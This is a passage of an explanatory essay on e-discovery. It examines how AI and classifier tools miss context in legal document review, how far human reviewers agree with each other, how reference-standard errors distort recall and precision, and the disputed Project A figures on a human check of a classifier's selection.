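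Metadata, the information stored with a file but not shown in its text, can supply the time of a message, its blind-copy recipients and the person whose files it came from. In a 2025 article for EDRM, Bales complains that lawyers often assume an AI tool uses this information when it has only the visible text. The tool may then guess a date from a phrase such as "last week", or an author from a greeting. Converting files to PDF before uploading them also removes the original metadata and gives the new file a new creation date. Bales recommends putting the relevant fields at the top of the prompt in a fixed format. For the sales manager's email, the model would then have the author and the time, but the time is of little use unless the model also has the time of the competitor's phone call.

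Retrieval lets software search the rest of the document set and pass the best matches to the model. Omrani and colleagues suggest it as a future improvement to their prototype. A&O Shearman's *AI In EDiscovery* (2026) cautions that such tools return only the highest-ranked passages, or those above a minimum score, and so shouldn't replace review where completeness matters. This is a strong objection to using retrieval to find all the responsive documents, but a weaker one when the aim is to explain one document, since a single good passage may be enough. The software still needs something to search for, such as "the golf weekend". A message that reads "sure — let's do it!" gives it only a sender and a time.

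An agent can go further by using the results of one search to choose the next. The software company Syllo sells a system that divides the work among several language models. Some extract what the company calls "learnings" from documents, others combine these across the set, and others check the results. *Agentic AI Document Review Is Transformative for Complex Litigation* (Tai, Chivers and colleagues, 2025) reports an average estimated recall of 97.8% and an average precision of 79.7% over Syllo's last ten completed responsiveness reviews. These are the vendor's own figures, and the white paper doesn't compare them with results from the same system without shared learnings, so they can't show how much sharing helped. The US law firm Ballard Spahr, whose head of litigation contributed to the white paper, has rolled out Syllo's platform to the whole firm (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

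An agent that carries notes forward can also carry mistakes forward. If it wrongly takes "the golf weekend" literally early on, it may search less for related messages and interpret the ones it finds as being about golf. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) calls this trajectory collapse and points out that recall and precision, measured only at the end, don't reveal where the error began. It proposes bringing in a lawyer whenever the system's uncertainty passes a set threshold. This would help with messages that look ambiguous, but an agent has little reason to be uncertain about a message that appears to be about golf.

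None of these methods can recover what the competitor said on an unrecorded call.

### Adding context from people

Lawyers can put some outside context into the prompt as a list. Relativity's *Developing prompt criteria*, updated in September 2026, describes separate fields for an overview of the case, people and their aliases, organisations, special terms, and anything else the model should know. Relativity's *Best practices* gives the example of Dave, who goes by "Skip" and also writes from a private address, skippy78@gmail.com. Everlaw, a rival vendor, likewise tells lawyers in *Best Practices to Configure Coding Suggestions* to include facts that are unlikely to appear in the documents.

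Such a list can supply many of the facts from the previous section. One line can identify Karen as a competitor's head of sales, another can explain the golf weekend, and a third can state whether manufacturers in the trade give dealers exclusive territories. Without the relevant line, a model may pass over a document entirely. Relativity's *Generative AI considerations in aiR for Case Strategy* describes this problem in a related product, which extracts facts from documents one at a time. If a document uses only a project's early code name, and the tool has not been given that name as another name for the project, it may not connect the document to the project.

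The lists have to be short. Relativity's review tool limits the whole prompt to 15,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 words. The company recommends a case summary of at most 20 sentences and at most 20 entries each for people, organisations and terms. It warns that longer summaries tend to weaken the prompt and produce more borderline results. A large price-fixing case may well involve more than 20 people whose roles matter. Lawyers can save space by leaving out details the model can infer, such as ordinary company email addresses.

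A case chronology gives the order of events. If it includes the line "12 March, 10.10: competitor telephones sales manager to propose a common price", and the prompt also shows that the manager wrote his email at 10.20, the model can connect the two. Telephone records could show when the call took place but not what was discussed.

Witness interviews are therefore the only one of these methods that can recover what people said in unrecorded conversations. Omrani and colleagues note that facts from interviews already lead lawyers to collect and review more documents, so adding them to a prompt is a small step. However, A&O Shearman points out that the other side may ask to see the prompts, and that the law on whether it can have them is still developing. A company's lawyers may therefore not want to include the manager's private account of the call. The account may also be false. If he tells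 them that the call was about lunch and they add this to the prompt as background, the model will probably interpret his emails on that basis.

If a witness's testimony or a new claim changes the case after the first review, the lawyers can revise the instructions and run the review again. Tai and colleagues argued in 2025 that repeated passes over a large set were often too slow and expensive with tools that read documents one by one, and that Syllo's system could add an issue without starting again. Speed is now less of an obstacle. Sexton says in *Generative AI Document Review*, on Relativity's blog, that 75,000 documents were once estimated to take 76 hours and now take about two. The price is harder to judge because Relativity declined to give figures when Cormack and Grossman asked about its charges for heavy use for *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*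 (2026).

Training a classifier takes little computing time. Cormack and Grossman trained one in eight seconds, after less than an hour of preparing the documents. But when the theory of the case changes, the labels still reflect the old one, so lawyers have to read documents again. Relabelling a training sample of 2,000 documents at 50 an hour would take 40 hours.

### Has anyone measured the effect?

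A direct test would run the same model over the same documents twice, once with only the request and once with added context, and compare both sets of decisions with those of people who knew the facts. Nobody appears to have published such a test of document review in 2025 or 2026. Relativity lists insufficient context among the most common sources of confusion for its tool, and Everlaw tells users that the quality of their written criteria determines the results, but neither company gives a figure for the effect.

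The closest evidence is Cormack and Grossman's October 2026 study, which reanalysed a test by the law firm Redgrave. Redgrave had run Relativity's language-model tool on 45,004 documents from litigation over opioid painkillers. Cormack and Grossman trained a classifier on first-level reviewers' decisions about 2,000 of those documents. The classifier received no written background, yet it performed about as well as the language model with its prompt.

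This suggests that labels can sometimes substitute for written context. It doesn't show that context is useless, because the reviewers may have had plenty of it when they made their decisions, and the study didn't vary the language model's prompts, which remain confidential. The model may also have learned about the companies, drugs and allegations from press coverage during training, which it couldn't do for a private dispute between two manufacturers. Cormack and Grossman warn that results from heavily publicised cases like the one studied may not carry over to obscure ones.

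### Can lawyers simply write down what they know?

If a lawyer's advantage over software consists of facts, she can write those facts down, and a model can apply them to every document without fatigue. Current limits on input length are a weak objection, because they belong to particular products and models' capacity for long inputs has grown quickly. Lawyers could in principle supply a hundred pages of interview notes with every document, if they were willing to pay for the processing and the extra material didn't make the model less accurate.

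The lawyer may not know which facts matter until she reads the document. She may have heard in an interview that the manager took a call from a competitor on the morning of 12 March, and not thought it important. When she opens an email from that morning reading "sure — let's do it!", she remembers the call. Nobody would have included it in a 20-sentence case summary beforehand, because only the email made it important.

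Practitioners deal with this problem by reading a sample first. Sexton, who works for the review company JND, says that looking at documents early provides context essential for writing the prompt. In the same article, Michallynn Demiter of Bayer reports that whenever her team sampled from groups of similar documents, "something has come up that the case team was not expecting". A lawyer who knows the case typically reads 200 to 500 documents while the team revises the prompt. Sexton compares about four hours of a senior lawyer's time with 5,000 hours of review that the tool might replace. Their point about surprises is unflattering to the product, even though both speakers use the software and Relativity published their remarks.

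Sampling works best for gaps that affect many documents. If an unexplained nickname appears in 2,000 documents out of 100,000, a random sample of 500 will almost certainly include some of them. If a missing fact affects only 20 documents, the chance that the sample includes even one is

1 − (1 − 20/100,000)^500 ≈ 9.5%

Drawing the sample from groups of similar documents makes it more likely to include the golf weekend emails, because they share a phrase. It does little to help find the sales manager's reply, which resembles thousands of harmless ones. Whoever reads that reply also has to know about the call to recognize that it is relevant, and a contract reviewer would not know about it.

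Software could help decide which documents those people should read. Lawyers can ask a model to look for signs that a conversation continued elsewhere. Relativity gives an email ending "Hang on, gotta run, more later" as an example of what its tool might quote in such a search. The lawyers could then ask the sender what happened next. That would work for many messages that openly refer to a call or a meeting. But "Lunch with Karen on Thursday" looks complete, and nothing in it would lead a model with no information about Karen to flag it.

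## How consistent are human reviewers, and did early classifiers beat them?

Whether software can replace first-level reviewers depends partly on how good those reviewers are. Two studies from 2010 and 2011 compared software with people on the same documents, and both favoured the software. Keeling and colleagues say Judge Peck relied heavily on these studies when he approved predictive coding in *Da Silva Moore*, and they think courts and commentators have read too much into both. Reviewers also disagree so often that it is hard to say whose answers should count as correct, a difficulty that affected both studies and affects every later comparison.

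### Three human reviews of the same documents

When Verizon bought the telecoms company MCI, the US Department of Justice asked for documents to check the deal's effect on competition. A team of 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million documents in about four months, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 a document.

*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) used the results for an experiment. About two years after the original review, two teams of five experienced reviewers, Team A and Team B, each judged a random sample of 5,000 of the documents without knowing the original decisions. Two companies also ran their automated systems, C and D, over 1.8 million documents from the case.

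The original lawyers had marked 488 of the 5,000 documents responsive. Team A marked 1,209 and Team B marked 1,438.

| Reviews compared | Same decision | Both marked responsive | At least one marked responsive | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and Team A | 75.6% | 238 | 1,459 | 16.3% |
| Original and Team B | 72.0% | 263 | 1,663 | 15.8% |
| Team A and Team B | 70.3% | 580 | 2,067 | 28.1% |

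Making the same decision on 70% to 76% of documents sounds respectable, but most of the sample was irrelevant, and agreeing on irrelevant documents is easy. If the original lawyers and Team A had picked the same numbers of documents at random, they would still have agreed on about 71%. Overlap is a stricter measure, because it ignores the documents that both sides rejected:

overlap = documents both marked responsive / documents at least one marked responsive

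Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, calculated the overlaps in the table. They also cite an experiment by Ellen Voorhees in which professional searchers judged documents on 49 general topics and their overlaps were 42% to 49%. The Verizon reviewers had lower overlaps, although lawyers might expect to do better because a request for documents is more precise than an ordinary search topic. In another study of legal review, Barnett and Godjevac compared seven teams. Pairs of teams made the same decision on 66% to 85% of documents, and no team was clearly better than the others.

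Roitblat and colleagues reasoned that software would be a reasonable substitute for people if it agreed with the original review at least as often as a second human team did. Systems C and D passed this test, agreeing with the original lawyers on 83% and 84% of documents. Part of their advantage came from marking fewer documents responsive than either human team did. They marked 16% and 17% of the set, which was closer to the original lawyers' 9%.

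The systems' scores depend on treating the original production as correct, and there is little reason to think it was. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the study's three authors, ruled on the 1,487 documents on which Teams A and B disagreed. Grossman and Cormack combined his rulings with the decisions the teams agreed on and used the result as a second reference standard.

| | Recall, original standard | Precision, original standard | Recall, Oot's standard | Precision, Oot's standard |
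|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 48.8% | 19.7% | 77.1% | 60.9% |
| Team B | 53.9% | 18.3% | 83.6% | 55.5% |
| System C | 45.8% | 27.1% | not scored | not scored |
| System D | 52.7% | 29.5% | not scored | not scored |

The teams' decisions are the same in both halves of the table, yet changing the reference standard raises their F1 from about 28% to 67% or 68%. That difference is far bigger than the one between people and software. Neither system has a score on Oot's standard. One had used his rulings to make its own decisions, and Keeling and colleagues complain that the study doesn't report how the other performed.

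By Oot's standard, 955 of the 5,000 documents were responsive, and the original lawyers had marked only 216 of them, a recall of 23%. Either the $13.6 million review missed most of the responsive documents or the later reviewers read the request much more broadly, and the counts alone can't show which. A blog post by OrcaTec (2011), Roitblat's company, explains how the second could happen. Reviewers who are unsure about a document need some threshold for marking it responsive, and that threshold depends on how many responsive documents they expect and which kind of mistake they think is worse.

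### The TREC 2009 comparison

Grossman and Cormack used data from the 2009 legal track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The track gave eleven teams 836,165 Enron emails and attachments, an invented lawsuit and seven requests for documents. Teams could combine software and people however they liked. For each request, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority advised the teams and wrote guidelines for human reviewers, who judged a sample of about 7,000 documents. Teams could appeal the reviewers' decisions to the Topic Authority, whose ruling was final. The corrected decisions became the reference standard.

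The organisers wanted the human decisions only for scoring the teams, but Grossman and Cormack also scored the reviewers' first-pass decisions against the same corrected standard to estimate how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection. They compared these estimates with the results of two teams. One team, which included Cormack, was from the University of Waterloo, where he works. The other was from H5, a search company.

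| Request | First-pass reviewers | Teams' recall | Teams' precision | Reviewers' recall | Reviewers' precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201: prepaid commodity deals | Mainly law students | 77.8% | 91.2% | 75.6% | 5.0% |
| 202: deals under an accounting rule | Mainly law students | 67.3% | 88.4% | 79.9% | 26.7% |
| 203: financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5% | 69.2% | 25.2% | 12.5% |
| 204: destroying documents | Professionals | 76.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 25.5% |
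| 207: football and gambling | Professionals | 76.1% | 90.7% | 79.0% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 84.7% | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The teams' average precision was far higher than the reviewers', and the difference was statistically significant, but the difference in average recall was not significant. On Topic 207, about football, the reviewers' F1 was slightly higher. People on the two teams read an average of only 1.9% of the collection for each request.

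Only Waterloo used a trained classifier. Its team first ran searches and judged about 12,500 documents, at 22 seconds each. The team used those judgements to train a spam filter that Cormack's group had developed, which then ranked the remaining documents. The team read about 50,000 of the top-ranked documents, at roughly three seconds each. The work took 118 hours for four requests. H5 handled only request 204. It read 20,000 documents and wrote many narrow search rules, each meant to find a few documents with very few mistakes.

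### Was it a fair contest?

Keeling and colleagues draw many of their objections from two specialists in search technology, William Webber and William Dimm. Dimm points out that people had checked the software's output. At Waterloo, somebody had read every document the team submitted, so nobody can say how much of the team's precision came from the classifier and how much from people removing its mistakes. This matters because the study's clear advantage was in precision, which is what such a check improves. Grossman and Cormack themselves wrote that both methods combined human and computer input and that neither applied technology without human judgement.

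Grossman and Cormack had also picked the two teams they thought most likely to beat the reviewers, knowing that these teams had the best results on their requests. They disclosed this and multiplied their significance values by eleven, the number of teams, to allow for it. Dimm's comparison includes all the teams, whose 24 sets of results averaged 51.3% precision and 41.4% recall, well below the reviewers' 59.3% recall. That average covers two requests that Grossman and Cormack left out, one of which had no reliable reference standard. On the five they used, the average was about 49% recall and 56% precision. A lawyer buying software in 2011 could conclude that a skilled team might outperform an ordinary review, but not that a typical team would.

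Many of the reviewers were volunteer law students, and Keeling and colleagues doubt that such students match practising lawyers. The results don't fit this objection very well. Students found more than three-quarters of the responsive documents for requests 201 and 202, while lawyers at professional review companies found 25% and 37% for requests 203 and 204. The students had very low precision, but so did the professionals on 203 and 204.

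Webber suspects poor supervision instead. He removed the reviewers who marked documents relevant at rates far from the median and gave their share to the others. The results generally improved on every request except one, where the original review already seemed well run. This suggests better management would have narrowed the gap.

The appeals may also have favoured the teams. Nobody argued for the reviewers, and the Topic Authorities knew that every appeal came from a team. The eleven teams appealed an average of 31.8% of the decisions they disagreed with, but of the two teams in the study, one appealed more than half and the other 97.5%. Teams won about 89% of all appeals, which might mean that the reviewers had made obvious mistakes or that the teams had persuaded the Topic Authorities. Grossman was the Topic Authority for request 204, the one H5 completed.

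Sample weighting could magnify any bias in the appeals. The organisers sampled lightly from documents that no team had marked, so one of these could count up to 150 times as much as another document in the estimates. On one request, the students' precision was 5% with weighting and 41% without it. Weighting is needed to estimate precision for the whole collection, because most of the collection was irrelevant and people reading all of it would have had many more chances to mark an irrelevant document by mistake. But a few wrong rulings could change the weighted estimate a lot.

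Grossman and Cormack conceded at the time that Enron was famous, so the participants and Topic Authorities may have already known the story and the emails. They also conceded that some reviewer mistakes had gone unappealed and counted as correct. But they argued that the reviewers had advantages too, because their sample contained a higher proportion of relevant documents than the full collection and their guidance was more detailed than the teams'. For request 202, the guidelines named the transactions and companies involved, which the teams had to research for themselves. The students reached 79.9% recall on that request, the highest of any group of reviewers. The written context may have made the difference, but one request is too little evidence to establish that.

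Cormack and Grossman answered their critics in 2017 with *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, which reported simulations based on recorded human decisions. One simulation used decisions by professional assessors, most of them former analysts at the US National Security Agency. If these assessors had read every document, their average recall would have been 57% and their precision 69%. When software chose what they read, and a second assessor settled cases where the first assessor's decision differed from the software's, recall rose to 64% and precision to 82%, with about 4% as much reading.

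The other simulation used emails from the office of a former governor of Virginia, which Roger Christman, a state archivist, had reviewed as part of his job. His own review averaged 95% recall and 83% precision over three tasks. The software-assisted version averaged 93% recall and 88% precision, and cut the number of documents to read from about 310,000 to 137,000. Neither simulation relied on student volunteers or on appeals by competing teams. But people again played a large part in the final decisions, so neither simulation measured a classifier working alone. Keeling and colleagues, who use predictive coding in almost all their cases, later tested the combination of human review and a classifier in Project A.

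### Were the misses careless or debatable?

A reviewer who misses a document may have overlooked something obvious or made a reasonable choice about a borderline case. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 responsive documents that the professional reviewers had missed on requests 204 and 207, and sorted them by cause.

They called 65% of the misses inarguable errors. One was an email asking a colleague to pay $80 in fantasy football dues, which a reviewer had marked not responsive to the request about football. Another 31% came from misreading the definition of relevance. For example, the Topic Authority counted automatic warnings about full mailboxes as responsive to the request about destroying documents, because they told people to delete messages. A reviewer without the guidelines might reasonably have thought otherwise. Only 4% were open to real debate, such as an email joking that somebody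 probably watched "that manly Monday night Football".

Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, extended the test to all seven requests and to documents that reviewers had wrongly marked responsive. For each kind of mistake on each request, one of them read up to 50 documents on which the Topic Authority had overruled the reviewer. The Topic Authority was clearly right on nearly 90% of these documents and clearly wrong on roughly 5%, while about another 5% were arguable. Grossman and Cormack had expected most to be borderline.

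To show that disagreement doesn't prove there is no right answer, they also tested eleven people well known in electronic discovery, several of them judges. Each had to decide by eye which of 25 printed letter Ts were taller than they were wide. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, although a ruler would have given the right answer for every T.

Relevance has no objective measure, however, and the experts were less consistent than the overall figures suggest. Grossman reviewed again ten of her own rulings on request 204 that Cormack had found arguable or wrong, without seeing her earlier decisions. She confirmed five, reversed three and called two arguable. When Christman, the archivist, reviewed a sample of his emails again after more than two years, his old and new decisions overlapped by 60% to 81%, depending on the task. This is much higher than the 16% to 28% among the Verizon reviews,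 but he was one experienced person applying rules he used in his job.

The 2012 sample may also make debatable cases look rarer than they are, because it contained only successful appeals, and a team is more likely to win an appeal when the reviewer's mistake is plain. Other researchers disagree with the conclusion. e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) cites work by Webber, Praveen Chandar and Ben Carterette suggesting that the fuzziness of relevance judgements is inherent and not only a product of mistakes.

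### Experienced barristers on a real case

In 2024 Harbison, Grossman and colleagues reported in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* on reviewers who were neither students nor volunteers. They worked on an Irish lawsuit in which the administrators of a failed insurance company were suing its former auditors for about $1 billion. The set contained more than 300 million unique documents. The testing alone, which compared a leading commercial tool with one that Grossman and Cormack had built, cost around €3 million.

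The reviewers were barristers with experience of large reviews. They usually worked in pairs, with the same briefing and written material. The researchers had grouped 70 requests into ten broad categories. To measure agreement, they had each barrister also review 10% of their partner's documents. Agreement ranged from 56% to 97% across twelve reviews, and was above 80% in eight of them. The pair with the lowest agreement reached only 56% although they had conferred about what should count as relevant, and another pair had agreed 89% of the time on the same category.

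These percentages include the easy irrelevant documents, so they may overstate the barristers' consistency, as happened with the Verizon reviewers. Some disagreements were also large. For three categories, pairs of barristers graded each document on a four-point scale instead of choosing yes or no. In one of these categories, the two barristers differed by at least two points on 20% of the documents.

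Some reviewers' standards drifted as they worked. Four barristers reviewed one category in parallel, in batches of 200 to 500 documents. As the software ran out of relevant documents, the share that each barrister marked relevant should have fallen. For three of them it fell to 3%, by batches 35, 39 and 42. The fourth, Reviewer J, was still marking 86% relevant in batch 47, and his rate didn't reach 10% until batch 52. Reviewers like J had formed their own idea of relevance from documents they had already read, or had come to associate certain words with relevance, usually wrongly, even though they still had the correct criteria in their briefing notes.

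Having pairs of reviewers share 10% of their documents revealed drift quickly but did not stop it, and Harbison and colleagues thought there was little anyone could do to prevent it. They also concluded that relevance in lawsuits probably has no "gold standard", partly because the documents are often ambiguous. This conclusion differs markedly from that of the 2012 paper, though Grossman and Cormack co-wrote both. The instructions may partly explain the difference. The TREC reviewers had detailed guidelines for each request, while the Irish categories were broad and sometimes ambiguous. Two careful people can apply a vague request differently without either making a mistake.

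### Which disagreements come from missing context?

Missing facts don't always cause disagreement. Two reviewers who have never heard of the competitor's telephone call will probably both discard the sales manager's email, so even a 97% agreement rate doesn't measure how many documents like it there are.

When a document leaves out a relevant fact, reviewers can disagree because only one of them knows it, or because the text is so ambiguous that they guess differently. A reviewer who has just read the Enron lawyers' memo on the traders' code names will recognise "Fat Boy" in an email, while a colleague working through another batch may not. Paired reviewers mostly read different documents, so each learns different context from the set. Some of what looks like drift could therefore be learning, although the Irish researchers found that the patterns reviewers learned were usually wrong.

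The Irish study allows a rough check on how much case knowledge mattered. In five reviews, solicitors who knew the lawsuit well also judged the documents that each pair of barristers shared. If the barristers had mainly lacked facts that the solicitors had, each pair should have agreed with each other much more than with the solicitors, but they didn't. In one difficult category, the barristers agreed with each other on 74% of documents and with the solicitors on 72% and 69%. In another, they agreed with each other on 66% and with the solicitors on 74%. So the knowledge that the solicitors had and the briefing left out doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. The solicitors could not supply what people at the insurance company had said to each other but never written down.

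Grossman and Cormack's tests were even less likely to detect such gaps. The two researchers judged each document by its content, the request and the guidelines, and they had no category for mistakes caused by an unrecorded fact. They would seldom have seen a document whose relevance depended on a telephone call, because the reviewer, the team and the Topic Authority would all have lacked the same information.

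One of their inarguable errors shows that a confident reading can assume a lot. In January 2002 an Enron employee wrote, "I'll be shredding 'till 11am", and a reviewer marked the email not responsive to the request about destroying documents. The reviewer looks careless, but the email doesn't mention paper, and somebody who knew the writer might know that he was joking or going snowboarding.

To separate the causes, researchers could first ask reviewers to reread the documents they disagreed on with the instructions in front of them, which should catch most slips. They could then tell the reviewers what someone involved in the events knew and count how many decisions changed. Any remaining disagreement would be about what the request means. They would also need to include documents on which everyone had agreed, because reviewers who lacked the same information could all have made the same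 mistake. None of these studies did this. Their evidence suggests that carelessness and differing interpretations were the main causes of the disagreements they recorded, but it doesn't show how often all the reviewers were wrong together.

### What happens when the reference standard is wrong?

Even a careful reviewer can make a good tool look terrible. Suppose a set has 10,000 documents, of which 100 are relevant. A reviewer finds 80 of them and wrongly marks 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 documents. Her decisions become the reference standard, so it lists 278 documents as relevant. A perfect tool then marks exactly the 100 that really are. Only 80 of these are on her list, so the tool's apparent recall is

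80 / 278 = 29%

Its apparent precision is 80 / 100, or 80%. In effect, her precision has become the tool's recall, and her recall has become its precision. If p is the proportion of relevant documents, s the share of them she finds and f the share of irrelevant documents she marks by mistake, a perfect tool's apparent recall is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The rarer the relevant documents are, the worse the distortion becomes, even if the reviewer's error rates stay the same.

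| Relevant documents in 10,000 | Correctly marked by reviewer | Wrongly marked by reviewer | Perfect tool's apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 180 | 82% |
| 100 | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 10 | 8 | 200 | 4% |

At TREC in 2009, the best submissions on four requests had an estimated recall of less than 20% when the organisers scored them against the first-pass decisions, and about 80% after the appeals. Webber and other researchers attributed the change to bias among the reviewers. Cormack and Grossman think ordinary error rates explain it equally well, because the reviewers' sample represented more than 700,000 irrelevant documents, and even a small percentage of mistakes would add up to thousands.

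Reviewers can also make a tool look better than it is by being too strict. This is the Irish researchers' main objection to the elusion sample. Whoever reads the sample usually has a reason to find as few relevant documents as possible, since each one lowers the reported recall. In the first section's example, lawyers found 10 responsive documents among 440 discards and estimated recall at 80%. If they had applied a stricter standard than during the main review and accepted only five, the estimate would have been 89%.

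For each category, Harbison and colleagues ran two elusion tests on the commercial tool, one with the barristers who had done the review and one with a different pair. For one ambiguous category, the tests gave 98% and 100% recall, because the reviewers could justify calling almost every document in the sample irrelevant. For another, recall was 89% in the original pair's test and 15% in the new pair's.

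The researchers preferred a broader test that also checked documents the barristers had already judged and counted what a competing tool had found. In five of the six categories where they could compare the two tests, the original barristers' elusion test gave a higher recall. The researchers considered the broader test flawed too, but much more reliable. A companion paper, *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024), describes a way to compare technology-assisted and exhaustive human review without a validation sample that favours one of them from the start.

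Rereading the documents on which the reviewer and the tool disagree can correct much of the error in the tool's score. In the example with 100 relevant documents, the reviewer and the perfect tool disagree on 218 documents, the 20 she missed and the 198 she wrongly marked relevant. An expert who judged all 218 correctly would restore the tool's score to 100% after reading about 2% of the set.

This repair fails when the tool makes the same mistakes as the reviewer. A tool that copied all her decisions would leave the expert no disagreements to read. It would appear to have 100% recall and precision, although its true recall would be 80% and its true precision 29%. A classifier trained on her labels may learn some of her mistakes.

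## What does a human check add to a classifier's selection?

When lawyers use predictive coding, first-level reviewers usually read the documents the classifier selected and remove those they consider irrelevant before anything goes to the other side. This check can raise precision, but it can't raise recall, because the reviewers never see anything that scored below the cut-off. If the email "sure — let's do it!" scored below it, even a reviewer who had listened in on the telephone call would have no opportunity to mark the email as relevant.

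Keeling and colleagues measured the effect of a human check in a real case they call Project A. Keeling was then a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, and his co-authors worked for AT&T and for a consultancy that advises companies on this kind of review. They published their figures in 2020, in the same article as their criticism of the earlier studies. Grossman and Cormack, who invented continuous active learning, pointed out a mistake in the figures the following year. Neither group is neutral about predictive coding, but the disputed counts are now public, so anyone can redo the calculations.

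### How the Project A study worked

The case began with more than 10 million emails, Microsoft Office files, PDFs and other business documents. Lawyers labelled 9,359 of them to train a classifier, marking 2,341 responsive. They labelled another 1,596 to test it, marking 525 responsive. They set the cut-off score at the point where the classifier found 75% of the responsive documents. Its precision at that score was 80.69%, so reviewers could expect roughly one in five of the documents above the cut-off to be unresponsive.

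Subject-matter experts wrote the review protocol. First-level reviewers read the selected documents, and the experts checked the quality of their work. To test the review, Keeling and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,602 documents that had scored above the cut-off and had already been judged by the reviewers. Experts judged all of them again without seeing the reviewers' decisions.

### Three versions of the result

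The reviewers had kept 1,384 of the 1,602 documents and removed 218. The experts agreed that 161 of the 218 were irrelevant but judged the other 57 responsive. According to the 2020 article, these results showed that the human check had raised precision from 80.69% to 96.4% and lowered recall by 2.67 percentage points.

Precision after the check depends on how many of the 1,384 documents that the reviewers kept were really responsive, and the article gave no expert decisions for those. The 96.4% appears to come from a different calculation:

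1 − 57 / 1,602 = 96.4%

This is the share of the sample that the reviewers did not wrongly remove. It does not account for the irrelevant documents they let through, which lower precision.

Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, reconstructed the missing counts. If the classifier's precision was 80.69%, about 1,293 of the 1,602 documents were responsive. The reviewers removed 57 of these, leaving 1,236 responsive documents among the 1,384 they kept, for a precision of 89.31% and a recall of 71.69%.

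In their reply the same year, Keeling and colleagues accepted that they had miscalculated and published the full results.

| | Experts: responsive | Experts: not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers kept | 1,190 | 194 | 1,384 |
| Reviewers removed | 57 | 161 | 218 |
| Total | 1,247 | 355 | 1,602 |

The revised figures follow directly from the table:

precision before the check = 1,247 / 1,602 = 77.84%

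precision after the check = 1,190 / 1,384 = 85.98%

recall after the check = 75% × 1,190 / 1,247 = 71.57%

| Version | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original article, 2020 | 80.69% | 96.4% | 75% | 72.33% |
| Grossman and Cormack's correction | 80.69% | 89.31% | 75% | 71.69% |
| Authors' reply, 2021 | 77.84% | 85.98% | 75% | 71.57% |

The gain in precision shrank from nearly 16 points to about 8, while the loss of recall grew from 2.67 points to 3.43. The authors' revised figures are slightly less favourable to the reviewers than the critics' earlier estimate.

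The reviewers caught 161 of the classifier's 355 mistakes (45%), but they also removed 57 of the 1,247 responsive documents (4.6%). About one in four of the documents they removed should have stayed in.

Grossman and Cormack also objected that one study of one document set, without confidence intervals, can't establish anybody's superiority. The published counts give 95% confidence intervals of about 76% to 80% for precision before the check and 84% to 88% after it, and of 3.4% to 5.7% for the share of the selection's responsive documents that the reviewers removed. Sampling error therefore doesn't explain either the gain in precision or the loss of responsive documents, though both could be quite different in another case. The recall figures are less certain, because Keeling and colleagues assumed that the classifier had reached its 75% target and didn't measure its recall again by the experts'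 standard.

### Was the trade worth making?

In their reply, Keeling and colleagues argue that the check improved the review overall because F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight, went up:

classifier alone: F1 = 2 × 0.7784 × 0.75 / (0.7784 + 0.75) = 0.764

with the human check: F1 = 2 × 0.8598 × 0.7157 / (0.8598 + 0.7157) = 0.781

They give the second figure as 0.782, a difference too small to matter. The choice of F1 matters more. In their 2020 article, they called recall the more important measure for lawyers, regulators and courts. According to *An Uncommon Task* (2022), a study of how people design legal AI, the organisers of the Text Retrieval Conference's legal track also believed that recall should always come before precision in discovery. They adopted an F measure so that precision, which affects time and cost, would count as well.

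F1 belongs to a family of measures in which a number β sets the relative importance of recall:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 2 the measure is called F2, and it treats recall as twice as important as precision. On Project A's numbers it reverses the result:

classifier alone: F2 = 5 × 0.7784 × 0.75 / (4 × 0.7784 + 0.75) = 0.756

with the human check: F2 = 5 × 0.8598 × 0.7157 / (4 × 0.8598 + 0.7157) = 0.741

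The two options score the same when β is about 1.4. Nobody has shown that 1, 1.4 or 2 is the right value for a lawsuit, so neither score is enough to determine whether the check was worthwhile.

For each responsive document the reviewers wrongly removed, they correctly removed about 2.8 irrelevant ones (161 / 57). If withholding a responsive document is more than 2.8 times as bad as handing over an irrelevant one, the check did more harm than good, even without counting the reviewers' pay.

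The two sides in a lawsuit would disagree about that ratio, just as they disagree about cut-off scores. Keeling and colleagues stress that the reviewers kept hundreds of thousands of irrelevant documents out of the production. According to their reply, 75% recall required about 2.59 million responsive documents. If the classifier selected that many, the sample's rates imply that the reviewers removed about 330,000 irrelevant documents and about 118,000 responsive ones.

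Some irrelevant documents, such as those containing trade secrets, are also far more damaging to release than others. Keeling and colleagues worry most about privileged documents. The study counts every irrelevant document equally, so it can't show whether the 161 that reviewers caught included the more damaging ones.

A party can also raise precision without reviewers by raising the cut-off score. To match the reviewers in Project A, a higher cut-off would have to drop 218 documents from the sample, at least 161 (74%) of them irrelevant. That might be possible, since the documents just above a cut-off are the selected ones that the classifier scored lowest. Keeling and colleagues don't give the classifier's precision at higher cut-offs, so their study can't show that the reviewers did better than a higher cut-off would have.

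Lowering the cut-off could make up for the recall that reviewers lose, but it would give them more documents to read. In Project A the reviewers kept 95.4% of the responsive documents they saw, so the classifier would have needed 78.6% recall (75 / 95.4) for the whole process to reach 75%. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, say that a tool may need 85% to 95% recall on its own for the whole process to reach 70% to 80%.

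### A steeper trade in other data

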